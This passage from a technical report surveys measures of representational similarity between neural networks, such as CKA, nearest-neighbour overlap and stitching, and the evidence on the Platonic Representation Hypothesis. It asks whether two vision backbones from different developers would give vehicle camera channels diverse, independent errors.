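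| 1.1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 | None |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0 | 0 | None |

In the top row, the pedestrian's nearest neighbour in B is the cyclist, as it is in A. At 1.1, its nearest neighbour in B is the car, so the neighbour score drops from 1 to 0 while CKA barely changes. With thousands of images, the scores would change more smoothly. The stitching penalty is zero in every row because the linear layer can discard B's second feature. Stitching A into B would fail because A gives the pedestrian and the cyclist the same vector, and no later layer can separate them. Stitching can therefore show that one backbone captures a distinction the other has lost, which a symmetrical score such as CKA cannot.

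Nobody has found a measure that is best for every purpose. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandaita and Gerken, 2026) compared 24 existing measures on networks that differed only in their random seeds, and checked whether less similar networks also differed more in accuracy. For image classification, CKA's correlation with the accuracy gap was 0.36 for one architecture and −0.20 for another.

### Scores that arise by chance

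Two unrelated networks can get a high CKA if there are too few images. The numerator, ‖YᵀX‖², is a sum over all pairs of images, including each image paired with itself. Each pair contributes the dot product of the two images' vectors in A times their dot product in B. When an image is paired with itself, both dot products are squared lengths, which are never negative, so these self-pairs raise the score whether or not the networks agree. In the four-image example, they contribute 8 of the sum's 16.

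Suppose that two unrelated networks each give n images d features, all of them independent random numbers from the same bell curve with a variance of 1. The squared length of each vector is then about d, so the n self-pairs add about n × d² to the numerator. Pairs of different images are as likely to add as to subtract, and cancel on average. In the denominator nothing cancels, because each network is compared with itself. It comes to about n × d² from the self-pairs plus n² × d from the other pairs. So

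CKA by chance ≈ nd² / (nd² + n²d) = d / (n + d).

Two networks with nothing in common still score about 0.5 with 1,024 features and 1,024 images. Lowering the score to 0.01 takes about 100,000 images.

Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give nearly the same formula and extend it to networks of different widths. They compared a random table of 1,024 images and 1,024 features with other random tables that had between 10 and 250,000 features. Their formula predicts that the uncorrected score rises from about 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. The problem also affected their comparison of image networks with brain scans of people looking at 720 pictures, where shuffling which scan belonged to which picture lowered the uncorrected score only slightly. A buyer who compares small backbones with each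 other, and then large ones with each other, on the same 1,000 images might conclude that the large ones are more alike when they are only wider.

Real features vary more in some directions than others, which usually makes the chance level lower than the formula's value. Shi and colleagues give an exact expression for the average CKA when n images are paired at random: √(P_A × P_B) / (n − 1). P is the participation ratio, an effective number of dimensions, and equals (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ is the variance along each principal direction. A backbone with 1,024 features whose variance is spread evenly over 20 directions has a P of 20, and two such backbones would score about 0.02 by chance on 1,024 images.

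In the four-image example, P is 1 for A and 2 for B, so the chance level is √2 / 3 = 0.47. Checking by hand gives the same average, since two thirds of the ways to shuffle A's four images give a CKA of 0.71 and one third give 0. The score of 0.71 is therefore no evidence that the two networks are related.

The neighbour score has a chance level of k / (n − 1), regardless of the networks' width. For k = 10 and n = 1,024 images, this is about 0.01.

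Debiased CKA removes the self-pairs and adjusts for the centring. It averages zero for unrelated networks and can be negative. In the example, the correct pairing scores 0.5, while the shuffled pairings score 0.5 two thirds of the time and −1 otherwise, which averages zero. The correction assumes that the engineer has all of a network's features. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) shows that debiased CKA is too low when the features are only a sample, as in recordings from some of a brain's neurons. By the paper's formula, two identical representations with 300 effective dimensions would score only about 0.4 if the researcher recorded 200 neurons from each. An engineer with the complete backbone can avoid this by using every feature.

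### The best of many layers

A backbone has many layers, and it is not obvious which layer of one backbone to compare with which layer of another. Khandaita and Gerken note that researchers often score every pair of layers and report the highest result. Two backbones with 24 layers each have 576 pairs. If the scores of unrelated layers were independent and normally distributed around chance, the highest of 576 would be about three standard deviations above chance. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effect is smaller, but deeper networks still score higher just because there are more pairs to choose from.

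Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, demonstrated this with artificial networks whose layers were pure noise. The best CKA was higher with 128 layers than with 2. They propose a correction that works for any similarity score and covers both width and depth:

1. Compute the score as usual, including the choice of the best pair of layers.
2. Shuffle the order of the images for one network, using the same order for all its layers, so that its vector for a pedestrian may be paired with the other network's vector for a truck.
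3. Repeat the whole calculation, again choosing the best pair of layers.
4. Do this a few hundred times and find the threshold that only 5% of the scores exceed.
5. Subtract the threshold from the original score, divide by 1 minus the threshold, and replace any negative result with 0.

If two backbones score 0.60 and the threshold is 0.50, the corrected score is (0.60 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.20. A perfect score of 1 stays at 1. The four-image pair gets 0 because its score and threshold are both 0.71.

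Shuffling individual images is valid only if the images are interchangeable. Consecutive frames from one drive are not, because they show nearly the same scene. Gröger and colleagues say that grouped data need restricted shuffles that keep the groups intact. For driving footage, this could mean swapping whole drives of equal length.

Shi and colleagues object that the correction can distort comparisons between models when it is applied to the best of many layers. The layers with the highest chance level tend to set the threshold, and they may not be the layers that matched best. For example, if a pair of small networks scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.10, and a pair of large networks scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, the corrected scores are 0.33 and 0.29, which reverses their order. In one family of language models, LLaMA-1, the correction changed the trend of CKA with model size from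 0.68 to −0.85. This matters for the dispute over whether large models converge. A vehicle maker can largely avoid the problem by fixing the layers in advance, for instance by comparing only the features that each channel's head receives. Debiased CKA also helps, because its chance level is zero for every pair of layers. Its typical chance deviation is 0.0014 on 1,024 images but 0.03 on 50, according to Shi and colleagues' formula.

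### The choice of images

All these scores depend on the set of images used to compare the networks. For example, if 100 images from the same four classes as before include 45 pedestrians, 45 trucks, 5 cyclists and 5 cars, the CKA of the same two networks is 0.91 instead of 0.71. Pedestrians and trucks differ in both of B's features, so on most of these images the second feature only repeats the first. The difference between the networks would show up on the cyclists and cars, but there are too few of them to affect the score much.

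Similarity scores also depend on the number of images. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that linear CKA was stable across repeated draws of 10,000 images from ImageNet. A version of CKA that emphasises nearby images still varied slightly more, even with 30,000. A larger set also changes what the neighbour score measures. Among 1,024 images, a car's ten nearest neighbours may include wheeled vehicles of almost any kind, whereas among millions they may all be cars of the same model or in the same pose. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) compared an image network with a language network that read the captions. With k = 10, the score fell from 0.135 on 1,024 pairs to 0.008 when they searched for neighbours among 15 million. The score stayed stable for pairs of networks that both worked on images or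 both on text.

For a safety case, the images that matter most are rare. If one road image in a thousand shows a wheelchair user, two backbones could represent wheelchair users in completely different ways without visibly changing the overall CKA. An engineer can compute a separate score on those images alone, but even unrelated networks score high on small sets. With 200 images and 1,024 features that vary equally in all directions, their uncorrected CKA would be about 0.84.

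## Do large vision models converge on a shared representation?

Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that networks converge on one shared statistical model of reality as they grow more capable, even if they differ in training objective, data, and whether they take in images or text. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. If all capable vision networks ended up with nearly the same representation, a buyer who changed developer would get much the same features. Much of the dispute is about whether networks become more alike as they improve, but a vehicle maker choosing two backbones today mostly needs to know how alike current networks are.

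### What the hypothesis claims

The Platonic representation hypothesis is named after Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows that real objects cast on a wall. Images and sentences correspond to the shadows, and a network that learns from enough of them is supposed to recover the structure of the world that produced them.

Huh and colleagues make this precise for a simplified world of separate events. They consider networks that learn to tell pairs of observations that occur close together from pairs drawn at random. Under ideal conditions, the best such network gives two observations a and b a similarity of

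log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))],

plus a constant. P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each. Suppose cyclists appear in 2% of street scenes and bus lanes in 5%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.1% of scenes. If they actually do so in 0.4%, their similarity is log 4, or about 1.4. Now suppose that every event produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence. The sentences then have the same probabilities as the images, so a network trained on text arrives at the same similarities as a network trained on pictures.

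The Platonic Representation Hypothesis includes a small test on real data, using colours. It counts how often pairs of colours occur within four pixels of each other in small photographs, and separately measures how similar 20 colour words are to each other in language models' representations. Both methods roughly recover the arrangement of colours that people perceive.

Earlier stitching experiments showed that separately trained networks have partly interchangeable layers. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined part of a network trained on ImageNet to part of one trained on Places-365, a set of scene photographs, and the combination still performed well. Early layers were easier to exchange than late ones, which matters because a detection head relies heavily on late layers. Bansal and colleagues later obtained the low stitching penalties between networks trained with and without labels. Other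 researchers combined an encoder trained on English with a decoder trained on French without training any layer between them.

### The comparison of 78 vision networks

Huh and colleagues tested for convergence among 78 vision networks by running them on 1,000 photographs from Places-365 and computing mutual nearest-neighbour scores with k = 10. They measured competence on the 19 tasks of the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB), which include natural photographs and more specialised images. For each task they trained a linear classifier on each network's features and counted the task as solved if the network reached at least 80% of the best score among the 78. Networks that solved many tasks had similar neighbours, while those that solved few differed from the strong ones and from each other.

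The mix of networks makes this weaker evidence about commercial backbones. Only 17 of the 78 are vision transformers, including versions of CLIP and DINO and networks trained on ImageNet labels. The other 61 are convolutional networks. One of these has random weights, and most of the rest learned from dozens of separate image collections, many of them synthetic. A network trained only on artificial patterns will probably do badly on VTAB, and will probably represent images differently from a network trained on another kind of artificial pattern. The strong group presumably consists mostly of networks trained on real photographs, often from ImageNet or chosen to resemble it. The more competent networks therefore also have more similar training data, and the comparison can't show which of the two makes their representations alike.

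The result also depends on the measure. Huh and colleagues first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among networks of the same kind. They preferred the neighbour score because they did not think the distance between a network's representations of unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, was important. They also report that most of the measures they tried were highly correlated across the 78 vision networks.

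### Images against text

The more surprising result comes from comparing vision networks with language models, which have no type of input in common. Huh and colleagues gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to vision networks and the pictures' captions to language models, then checked whether a picture's nearest neighbours matched its caption's. Better models of either type matched models of the other type more closely. CLIP models matched language models most closely, as expected given that they were trained on captions, and fine-tuning them on ImageNet labels weakened the match.

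The highest score was 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of the ten nearest neighbours were the same. Chance would give only about 0.1 of a neighbour. The researchers leave open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement with major differences still to explain.

### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures towards a shared representation. The first is the number of tasks. Many representations let a network separate people from vehicles, but fewer will work if it must also judge distance, read signs and recognise materials. Modern training objectives often amount to many tasks at once. The second is capacity. If a best representation exists, small networks may each learn a different rough approximation of it, while large ones can get closer to it and therefore to each other. The third is a bias towards simple solutions.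 A very large network could fit the same images in many complicated ways, but training tends to find simple fits, and the researchers propose that this tendency gets stronger as networks get larger.

All three depend on what training rewards. If training does not penalise a network for representing a person in a bulky costume as a statue, more capacity alone will not correct the mistake, and a preference for simple solutions might even favour it.

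The researchers also describe limits to their hypothesis. Touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, so a network that learns from touch cannot fully match one that learns from photographs. Their mathematical argument holds strictly only if each observation captures everything about the event. Otherwise, two networks can agree only on what both types of input contain. This leaves room for real differences between a camera network and a lidar network, because lidar measures range directly and does not record colour as a camera does. Two cameras mounted side by side receive almost the same information, so this limit gives little reason to expect their networks to differ.

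The hypothesis may also fail for systems built for one purpose, because a shortcut may serve them better than a faithful model of the world. One example from Huh and colleagues is a vehicle that follows lanes on a highway. The hypothesis may therefore hold for a general backbone but not for the head that a vehicle maker trains on road scenes. Huh and colleagues also acknowledge that researchers tend to build systems that resemble human thinking and run well on the available hardware. Both tendencies could make networks alike for reasons unrelated to the structure of reality.

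### Does similarity still grow after correction?

Gröger and colleagues applied their shuffling correction for width and depth to all 204 pairings of 12 language models with 17 vision networks, using the same 1,024 Wikipedia items. For each measure, they then correlated the language models' capability with their similarity to the vision networks.

| Measure | Correlation with capability, uncorrected | Corrected |
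|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Unbiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest-neighbour score, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

After correction, the trend in the global measures, which use all pairwise relations, largely disappeared, while the trend in shared neighbours hardly changed. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which items lie near which. They found no such agreement on the distances between neighbours. The hypothesis is weaker than a claim of matching distances, because two networks that matched in every distance would also share all their neighbours, but not the reverse. All 204 pairs were still more similar than chance on both types of measure, so the correction cast doubt only on the growth in global similarity.

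Shi and colleagues think even this growth may be real. They object that correcting the best score among many layers can reverse a trend, and this objection applies directly to these results. When they fixed the layers in advance, at the middle or the end of each network, the correction did not change the sign of CKA's trend with language-model size. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question. But their explanation does not obviously cover the table's second row. Their formula gives unbiased CKA a chance level of zero at every layer, so if both groups computed the same version, the correction should have changed its trend very little.

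Results from newer language models give a separate reason for doubt. Koepke and colleagues took 19 language models from the original study and fitted a line relating their benchmark results to their similarity with DINOv2. They then used the line to predict the similarity of 36 more recent models. On four benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge, the line did worse than guessing the new models' average (R² between −0.58 and −1.75), and stronger models were no longer noticeably closer to DINOv2. On two benchmarks closer to ordinary language modelling, the line had some predictive value (R² of 0.30 and 0.49), but it had none when the researchers measured similarity with corrected CKA or RSA.

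This test changed only the language models. The vision networks were always the same four sizes of DINOv2, so the result doesn't show whether newer vision backbones are becoming more alike.

### How detailed is the agreement?

The strongest evidence against a fully shared representation is that image-text agreement fell from 0.135 to 0.008 when the set grew to 15 million items. For the single nearest neighbour, the score fell from 0.058 to 0.001. But the score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues always compared the nearest 1% of the set. The original test used ten neighbours out of 1,024, which is also about 1%, so it measured agreement on broad regions, such as pictures of vehicles. Vision and language networks largely group items the same way at that level, but they differ in which other picture they place closest to a given car.

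Short captions explain only part of this. The researchers had a language model write much longer descriptions of ImageNet pictures. Image-text agreement rose with description length until somewhere between 100 and 250 words, then levelled off well below the agreement between two vision networks. Image-text pairs reached 83 to 92% of the level for vision pairs with CKA, but only 51 to 58% with RSA, which gives equal weight to the finer ordering of distances.

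Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the fact that a point's ten nearest neighbours are closer to it in a larger set, but a fully shared representation would require agreement at short distances too.

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested distances and neighbours separately on the same 204 image-text pairs. As a global counterpart to shared neighbours, it counted the links that two networks' minimum spanning trees had in common. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the shortest total length that connects all items. After correction, this overlap grew with capability much as the neighbour score did, and the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the 204 pairs.

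They then gave each shared link or neighbour less weight if the two networks disagreed about its length. Its weight was

exp(−|log(length in A / length in B)| / τ),

where a smaller τ demands closer agreement, and both lengths are relative to the typical large distances in their own network. The next table shows how much weight a link keeps if its length differs by 10%, and how much of the original score remained on average.

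| τ | Weight of a link that differs by 10% | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91% | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | Below 0.01% | 5.8% | 5.5% |

Scores have to fall as the test becomes stricter, but their growth with capability also flattened, for both neighbours and trees. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

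The overlap between minimum spanning trees is weaker evidence for global convergence than it looks. Shi and colleagues prove that such a tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the image-text pairs they studied, these links made up about 88% of those the two trees shared, so tree overlap mostly repeats the neighbour score for k = 1. The trees shared more of the other links than chance would produce, but the number showed no established trend with size.

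Shi and colleagues resolve much of the dispute by ranking the kinds of agreement between networks by strength. Two networks that agree on every distance also agree on the order of all distances, which in turn means they agree on each item's nearest neighbours and on the spanning tree. The idealised argument for the Platonic hypothesis implies agreement on every distance, the strongest kind, but the main evidence for the hypothesis is shared neighbours, one of the weaker kinds.

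The paper also shows how networks can agree on the order of distances but not on the distances themselves. In a small theoretical model, two training objectives produce the same ordering, but where one gives a squared distance D, the other gives 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), with t a fixed setting of the model. For t = 0.5, squared distances of 1 and 2 become 1.26 and 1.73, so the larger is only 1.4 times the smaller instead of twice. Several of the paper's theoretical predictions failed in trained networks that did not meet the model's assumptions, so this is a possible mechanism, not an established cause. Such a difference would lower CKA but may add little useful diversity between two camera channels, because the same objects would still lie closest to a pedestrian in both representations.

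### What the tests show about two image networks

The criticisms so far are all based on comparisons with text, but both camera channels take images as input. As a control, Koepke and colleagues compared pairs of networks with the same type of input. Over the range where the image-text score for the single nearest neighbour fell about fiftyfold, the scores for these pairs fell by at most half.

The paper's main text gives a range of 0.35 to 0.62 for such pairs, with DINOv2 and CLIP as an example, but the appendix shows that the figures come from other pairs. A buyer could easily mistake this range for the similarity of backbones from two developers.

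| Pair | Made by | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B and 13B (text) | Same developer | Same nearest neighbour, up to 1 million items | 0.59 to 0.62 |
| DINOv2 base and giant | Both Meta | Same nearest neighbour, up to 1 million items | 0.35 to 0.45 |
| DINOv2 base and CLIP B/16 | Meta and OpenAI | Same nearest neighbour, up to 1 million items | Lower than the pairs above, but fairly stable; plotted without a stated figure |
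| Vision networks of one family | Same developer | RSA on ImageNet | About 0.95 |
| DINOv2 and DINOv3 | Both Meta | RSA on ImageNet | About 0.82 |

The top of the range comes from two language models, and the bottom from two sizes of one Meta backbone. Only the pairing of DINOv2 with CLIP compares models from different developers. Koepke and colleagues call DINOv2 and DINOv3 a cross-family pair, which is reasonable for their purpose, but Meta made both and used DINOv2's features to select DINOv3's training images. Gröger and colleagues also compared some vision networks with each other to study the effect of width, but only within a family. The 78 networks in the original study include models from several developers, but its averages do not separate same-developer pairs from cross-developer pairs.

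Vision networks can be similar even in the smaller variations in their features, such as those that separate one car from another. Koepke and colleagues compared networks using only the few directions along which each network's features vary most, then added the rest. For an image network and a text network, RSA was highest with three directions, at 0.75, and fell to 0.55 with all of them. For two vision networks, it fell by only 0.02 from its peak.

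The level of agreement still depends on which pictures are available for comparison. When the ImageNet set held only one picture per class, pairs of vision networks shared between 48 and 68% of their ten nearest neighbours. With twenty pictures per class, they shared 73 to 82%. Every network finds other pictures of the same kind of animal when there are any, but without them the closest matches are less obvious and differ more between networks, especially between small networks and between families. An unusual road user may also have few close counterparts among ordinary road scenes, so the agreement measured on common objects could overstate the agreement on rare ones, though ImageNet alone can't show by how much.

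The strongest criticism of the Platonic hypothesis offers little reassurance that two camera channels are diverse, because the test that shows vision and language networks differing in detail also shows vision networks remaining similar to each other. The evidence that this similarity holds across developers is thin, consisting mainly of one pair of older backbones and a set of averages. The difference between 0.95 within a family and 0.82 between two generations from Meta also suggests that a new training method can alter a representation even when the developer stays the same. A vehicle maker considering DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 should compute the scores for that pair on its own road images.

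### Shared data or shared reality?

Two vision networks could be alike because they model the same world or because they learned from the same pictures. The formula for ideal similarity shows how these explanations differ, because it uses the probabilities in the training data, which match those in the real world only if the data are a representative sample.

Suppose wheelchair users appear in 0.1% of real street scenes and pedestrian crossings in 5%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.005% of scenes. If they actually appear together in 0.01%, the similarity is log 2, or about 0.7. But people might rarely post photos of wheelchair users at crossings online. If the two appear together in only 0.001% of web images, the similarity is log 0.2, or about −1.6. Two developers who train on separate samples of web images would both arrive at about −1.6, so their networks would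 agree with each other but share the same error about real streets.

Some evidence suggests that models converge because they learn about the same world, rather than because they share training data. The stitched networks were trained on different image collections, ImageNet and Places-365, and the colour experiment found a similar arrangement of colours in pixels and in words. Vision and language networks also agree on broad categories, which cannot come from identical training files because one network learned from pictures and the other from text. But people choose what to photograph and what to write about, and often publish both on the same page. Koepke and colleagues think the broad agreement is what one would expect from overlapping internet data.

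Other evidence suggests that the similarity comes from the training data. Among the 78 networks, those trained on unusual image collections probably also had unusual representations. Huh and colleagues themselves expect larger networks to reflect the biases in their data more accurately, rather than remove them. The developers of the main backbones also share data sources, filters and teacher models, so some similarity would arise even if reality imposed no common structure.

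Both explanations could be true, and these comparisons of finished networks cannot show how much each contributes. A better test would train one architecture on two datasets from very different sources, such as web photographs and vehicle-fleet recordings, and train two different architectures on a single dataset. If the data are the main cause, the networks that share a dataset should be more alike than those that share an architecture. If reality is the main cause, changing the dataset should make little difference once both datasets are large and varied enough.

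The cause of the similarity affects what a buyer should look for. If it comes mostly from shared data, a second developer helps only to the extent that its images come from different sources, and a fleet operator's recordings could be more useful than another company's web crawl. If it comes mostly from the networks representing the same world, even separate data will produce similar backbones. That would be less alarming than it sounds, because networks that model the world accurately place pedestrians correctly, and agreeing on a correct position does no harm.

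## Do backbones with similar representations make the same mistakes?

A vehicle maker can't tell from a CKA score alone whether two backbones will make the same mistakes, because CKA gives most weight to the features that vary most, and the feature that matters for safety may vary very little. A second developer's backbone can detect pedestrians that the first misses even when the score is near 1, and both can miss the same pedestrians even when it is near 0.

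### Two misleading scores

Suppose that wheelchair users appear in one of every thousand road images, and that backbones A and B have two features each. Both have the same first feature, which follows something common, such as the brightness of the scene, and has a variance of 100. A's second feature is about 32 for images with a wheelchair user and 0 for all others, which gives it a variance of 1. B's second feature also has a variance of 1, but it is random noise. If the features are otherwise unrelated, then over many images

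CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) ≈ 0.9999.

A head trained on backbone A can detect wheelchair users, but no head trained on backbone B can. The two channels differ exactly where a safeguard is needed, even though their similarity score is almost perfect.

Now reverse the variances. A and B share the wheelchair feature, with a variance of 1, and each has an unrelated feature of its own with a variance of 100. Then

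CKA = 1² / (100² + 1²) ≈ 0.0001.

Both heads can now detect wheelchair users, and they do it with the same feature. If that feature stays at 0 for someone whose wheelchair is hidden under a rain cape, both channels miss that person. A buyer who chose this pair for its low score would have no protection against that failure.

### What similarity implies about a head's decisions

In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) show exactly how CKA relates to what the simplest possible head, a weighted sum of the features, can do. For each task, they give every image a target value, fit the best weighted sum on each network, multiply the two outputs for each image and add up the products. The total is large if the two heads give similar outputs. Linear CKA is the average of this total over many tasks, rescaled to lie between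 0 and 1.

The average runs over tasks in which the target values of different images are uncorrelated, so most of these tasks are random labellings that no vehicle maker would use. The heads are also penalized for large weights, which suppresses features with small variance because a head needs large weights to use them. In the first example, if both tasks have targets of the same size, the total is 10,000 for reading the brightness feature and 0 for finding wheelchair users, so the brightness task dominates the average.

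Penalizing the size of the head's output instead of its weights doesn't solve the problem. The same calculation then gives a version of canonical correlation analysis, which ignores the features' variances. Its score is 0.5 in both examples, so it doesn't distinguish the example where both backbones can detect wheelchair users from the one where at least one can't.

Harvey and colleagues also define a score for the worst task instead of the average one. This score is of little use to a safety engineer because it is never above zero when there are more images than features. In that case, there is always some labelling that cannot be decoded at all from one of the networks. They also suggest using a fixed set of relevant tasks, which is more practical. For a camera channel, these could be finding pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users.

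*Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that similarity matters. It shows that a measure of alignment between two networks can bound the error of the network made by stitching them together. But the bound applies to the expected error over all inputs. In the first example, a stitched network that missed every wheelchair user would be wrong on only 0.1% of images, so it could easily stay within the bound.

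### Same behaviour, different representations

Two networks can behave identically while their representations differ. A head can undo any invertible linear map of the features, so stretching some features a hundredfold can change CKA without changing any output, provided the head compensates. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Braun, Grant and Saxe that similarity of function and similarity of representation can be entirely unrelated.

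Davari, Horoi and colleagues altered the representations of practical networks and found that they could often change CKA easily without much effect on behaviour (*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, 2022). The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment in which researchers chose target CKA scores and adjusted several layers to reach them, while the networks' function stayed almost the same.

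Small changes in representation can also have large effects. *Causes of Catastrophic Forgetting in Class-Incremental Semantic Segmentation* (2022) compares networks that label every pixel of an image, before and after they learn additional classes. CKA showed only a minor change in the later layers, but stitching the old and new versions together revealed a severe loss of function.

Stitching measures something closer to behaviour than CKA does, but it can also hide differences. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) requires the connecting layer to translate between networks without adding capacity, but differences can stay hidden even when the layer meets this requirement. In the first example, connecting A's backbone to B's head doesn't increase the error, because the layer can drop the wheelchair feature. Connecting B's backbone to A's head would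 miss every wheelchair user, but the average error would barely rise. An engineer would have to test both directions and count the errors for each class separately.

### Do similarity scores track predictions?

These examples show that similarity scores can mislead. In the *ReSi* benchmark, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested how well the scores work in practice. They trained ten networks of each design on the same labelled images, changing only the random seed. For each design's 45 possible pairs, they measured the share of test images on which the two networks predicted different classes. They then checked whether pairs with lower similarity scores disagreed more often.

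Khandaita and Gerken report results for seven vision designs on 100 ImageNet classes. A correlation of 1 would mean that the similarity score ranked the pairs perfectly by disagreement, and 0 would mean that it did not help to rank them. Jaccard similarity, which is close to the mutual nearest-neighbour score, divides the number of neighbours two networks share by the number that appear in either network's list.

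| Network design | CKA | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| ResNet34 | 0.08 | 0.47 |
| ResNet101 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| VGG11 | 0.01 | 0.14 |
| VGG19 | −0.24 | −0.11 |
| ViT-B/32 | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| ViT-L/32 | −0.02 | −0.18 |

CKA was statistically significant only for ResNet18, not for the two vision transformers, which are the designs most like current backbones. Jaccard similarity, which Klabunde and colleagues recommend for vision, did better but also failed for the larger transformer.

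This test may underrate the similarity scores. Networks that differ only in their seed are probably all about equally similar, which leaves little to rank, and backbones from two developers differ much more. Other ReSi tests used networks that were deliberately trained differently. Some groups learned from images with planted clues to the label, and the clues were correct more often for some groups than for others. With ResNet18, CKA separated these groups perfectly. It also separated groups whose training labels were random to different degrees. So CKA can reveal that two networks learned from different cues, even if it can't predict which of two similar pairs will disagree more.

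Disagreement also doesn't measure joint failure, because two networks agree whether they both recognise a pedestrian or both mistake one for a post.

Ma, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation*, compared each image's 50 nearest neighbours in OpenAI's CLIP with those in Meta's DINOv2 and in a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. For each of nine datasets, they also trained a linear classifier on CLIP's features and measured how far its predicted probabilities were from the right answer. The classifier tended to do worse on images whose neighbours differed more between backbones, but the average rank correlation was only 0.18. Of two images picked at random, the one whose neighbours differed more would be classified worse about 59% of the time, ignoring ties.

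This is mildly good news for a buyer, since it suggests that some of one backbone's errors occur on images that another backbone represents differently. But the link is weak. Ma and colleagues also measured only the errors of CLIP's classifier, so their result doesn't show how often a second classifier would have been right.

### Comparing the decisions instead

An engineer can avoid much of this trouble by comparing only the part of each representation that affects a particular decision. Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, do this in four steps:

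1. Reduce each network's features to the 25 directions in which they vary most.
2. For two classes, such as cars and animals, find the axis that best separates them in each network.
3. Record each image's position on that axis. This is its decision variable, and a position near the middle means that the network can barely tell which class the image belongs to.
4. Within each class, correlate the positions in one network with those in the other, then average over all classes and pairs of classes.

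They also correct for noise by splitting each network's features into two halves and checking how well the halves agree. They correlate within each class because two accurate networks would otherwise score high just for separating cars from animals. The within-class correlation measures whether the same cars are difficult for both networks.

Signal detection theory gives a rough idea of what such a correlation means for safety. Suppose each channel misses a pedestrian when its decision variable falls below a threshold, each misses 1% of pedestrians, and the two variables are jointly normal. With no correlation, both channels miss the same pedestrian 0.01% of the time. This rises to about 0.056% with a correlation of 0.3 and about 0.17% with a correlation of 0.57, which is 17 times the rate for independent channels.

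Qian and colleagues found a correlation of 0.57 between two macaque monkeys, using recordings from the visual cortex while the animals looked at 3,200 images of objects. Correlations among 43 networks trained on ImageNet were broadly comparable. They were much higher within a family of networks (the same basic architecture in different sizes) than between families. All 43 networks had learned from the same images and labels, so architecture and training procedure still affected which images were difficult.

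Decision-variable correlation also tended to be higher when error consistency was higher. Error consistency measures how much two networks agree, beyond chance, in being right or wrong. This relationship is reassuring but unsurprising, because the researchers computed both measures from linear classifiers on the same features.

Keeping only 25 directions is a weakness of the method for rare classes, because it could discard a feature like the wheelchair feature before the comparison. An engineer who uses the method for rare road users should first check that the reduced features still separate those users from everyone else.

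### Agreement in representation, disagreement in answers

The results of two 2026 studies seem to conflict. Usama and Chang gave 800 reasoning problems to language models from eight families and measured how similar the models' representations were, using CKA. Similarity was higher on problems that most models failed (0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830), the opposite of what we would expect if similar representations led to shared success.

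Two models' representations were more similar on average when the models gave different answers (CKA 0.951) than when they gave the same one (0.906). The models' earlier layers were much more alike (0.875) than the later layers that lead to an answer (0.274). Mathematics was an exception, with higher similarity on easy problems (0.89) than on hard ones (0.76). The researchers suggest that arithmetic allows fewer correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways.

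The most useful result for a buyer comes from a control in which models with random, untrained weights had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, while trained models had 0.612. Untrained models can't solve any task, so the architecture may account for much of a high score, and nearly all current vision backbones share the same one. An engineer can check this by measuring the CKA between untrained copies of both backbones on the same images.

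The CKA scores in this study are uncorrected and come from only about 200 problems per group, so chance probably inflates them. But the neighbour score, which has a very low chance level, was also higher on hard problems (0.645 against 0.584) and for untrained models (0.592 against 0.435).

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) asked whether models also agree in how their representations affect their outputs. For each word, they computed the direction in a model's features that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They used the Jacobian, a table of how much each number in the last layer changes when a number in an earlier layer changes slightly, averaged over many texts. The direction is Jᵀu, where J is this table and u is the output layer's weights for that word.

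Across pairs of language models from different families, the debiased CKA of these directions reached 0.78 in late layers, compared with 0.002 when the words were shuffled. A single rotation, fitted on 6,000 words, could also map a new word's direction from one model to another, where it changed the output largely as expected. The rotation was 92% as effective as the best linear map.

This even worked between text and images. The researchers took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a language model trained only on text, rotated it into the vision-language model Qwen3-VL, and added it to one half of a picture with a dog on each side. The model then reported an elephant in that half only. This worked in 92% of tests with various objects. Rotated directions also steered image classifiers trained without text, but with only 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own directions. Two thirds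 of that effect also went to closely related classes.

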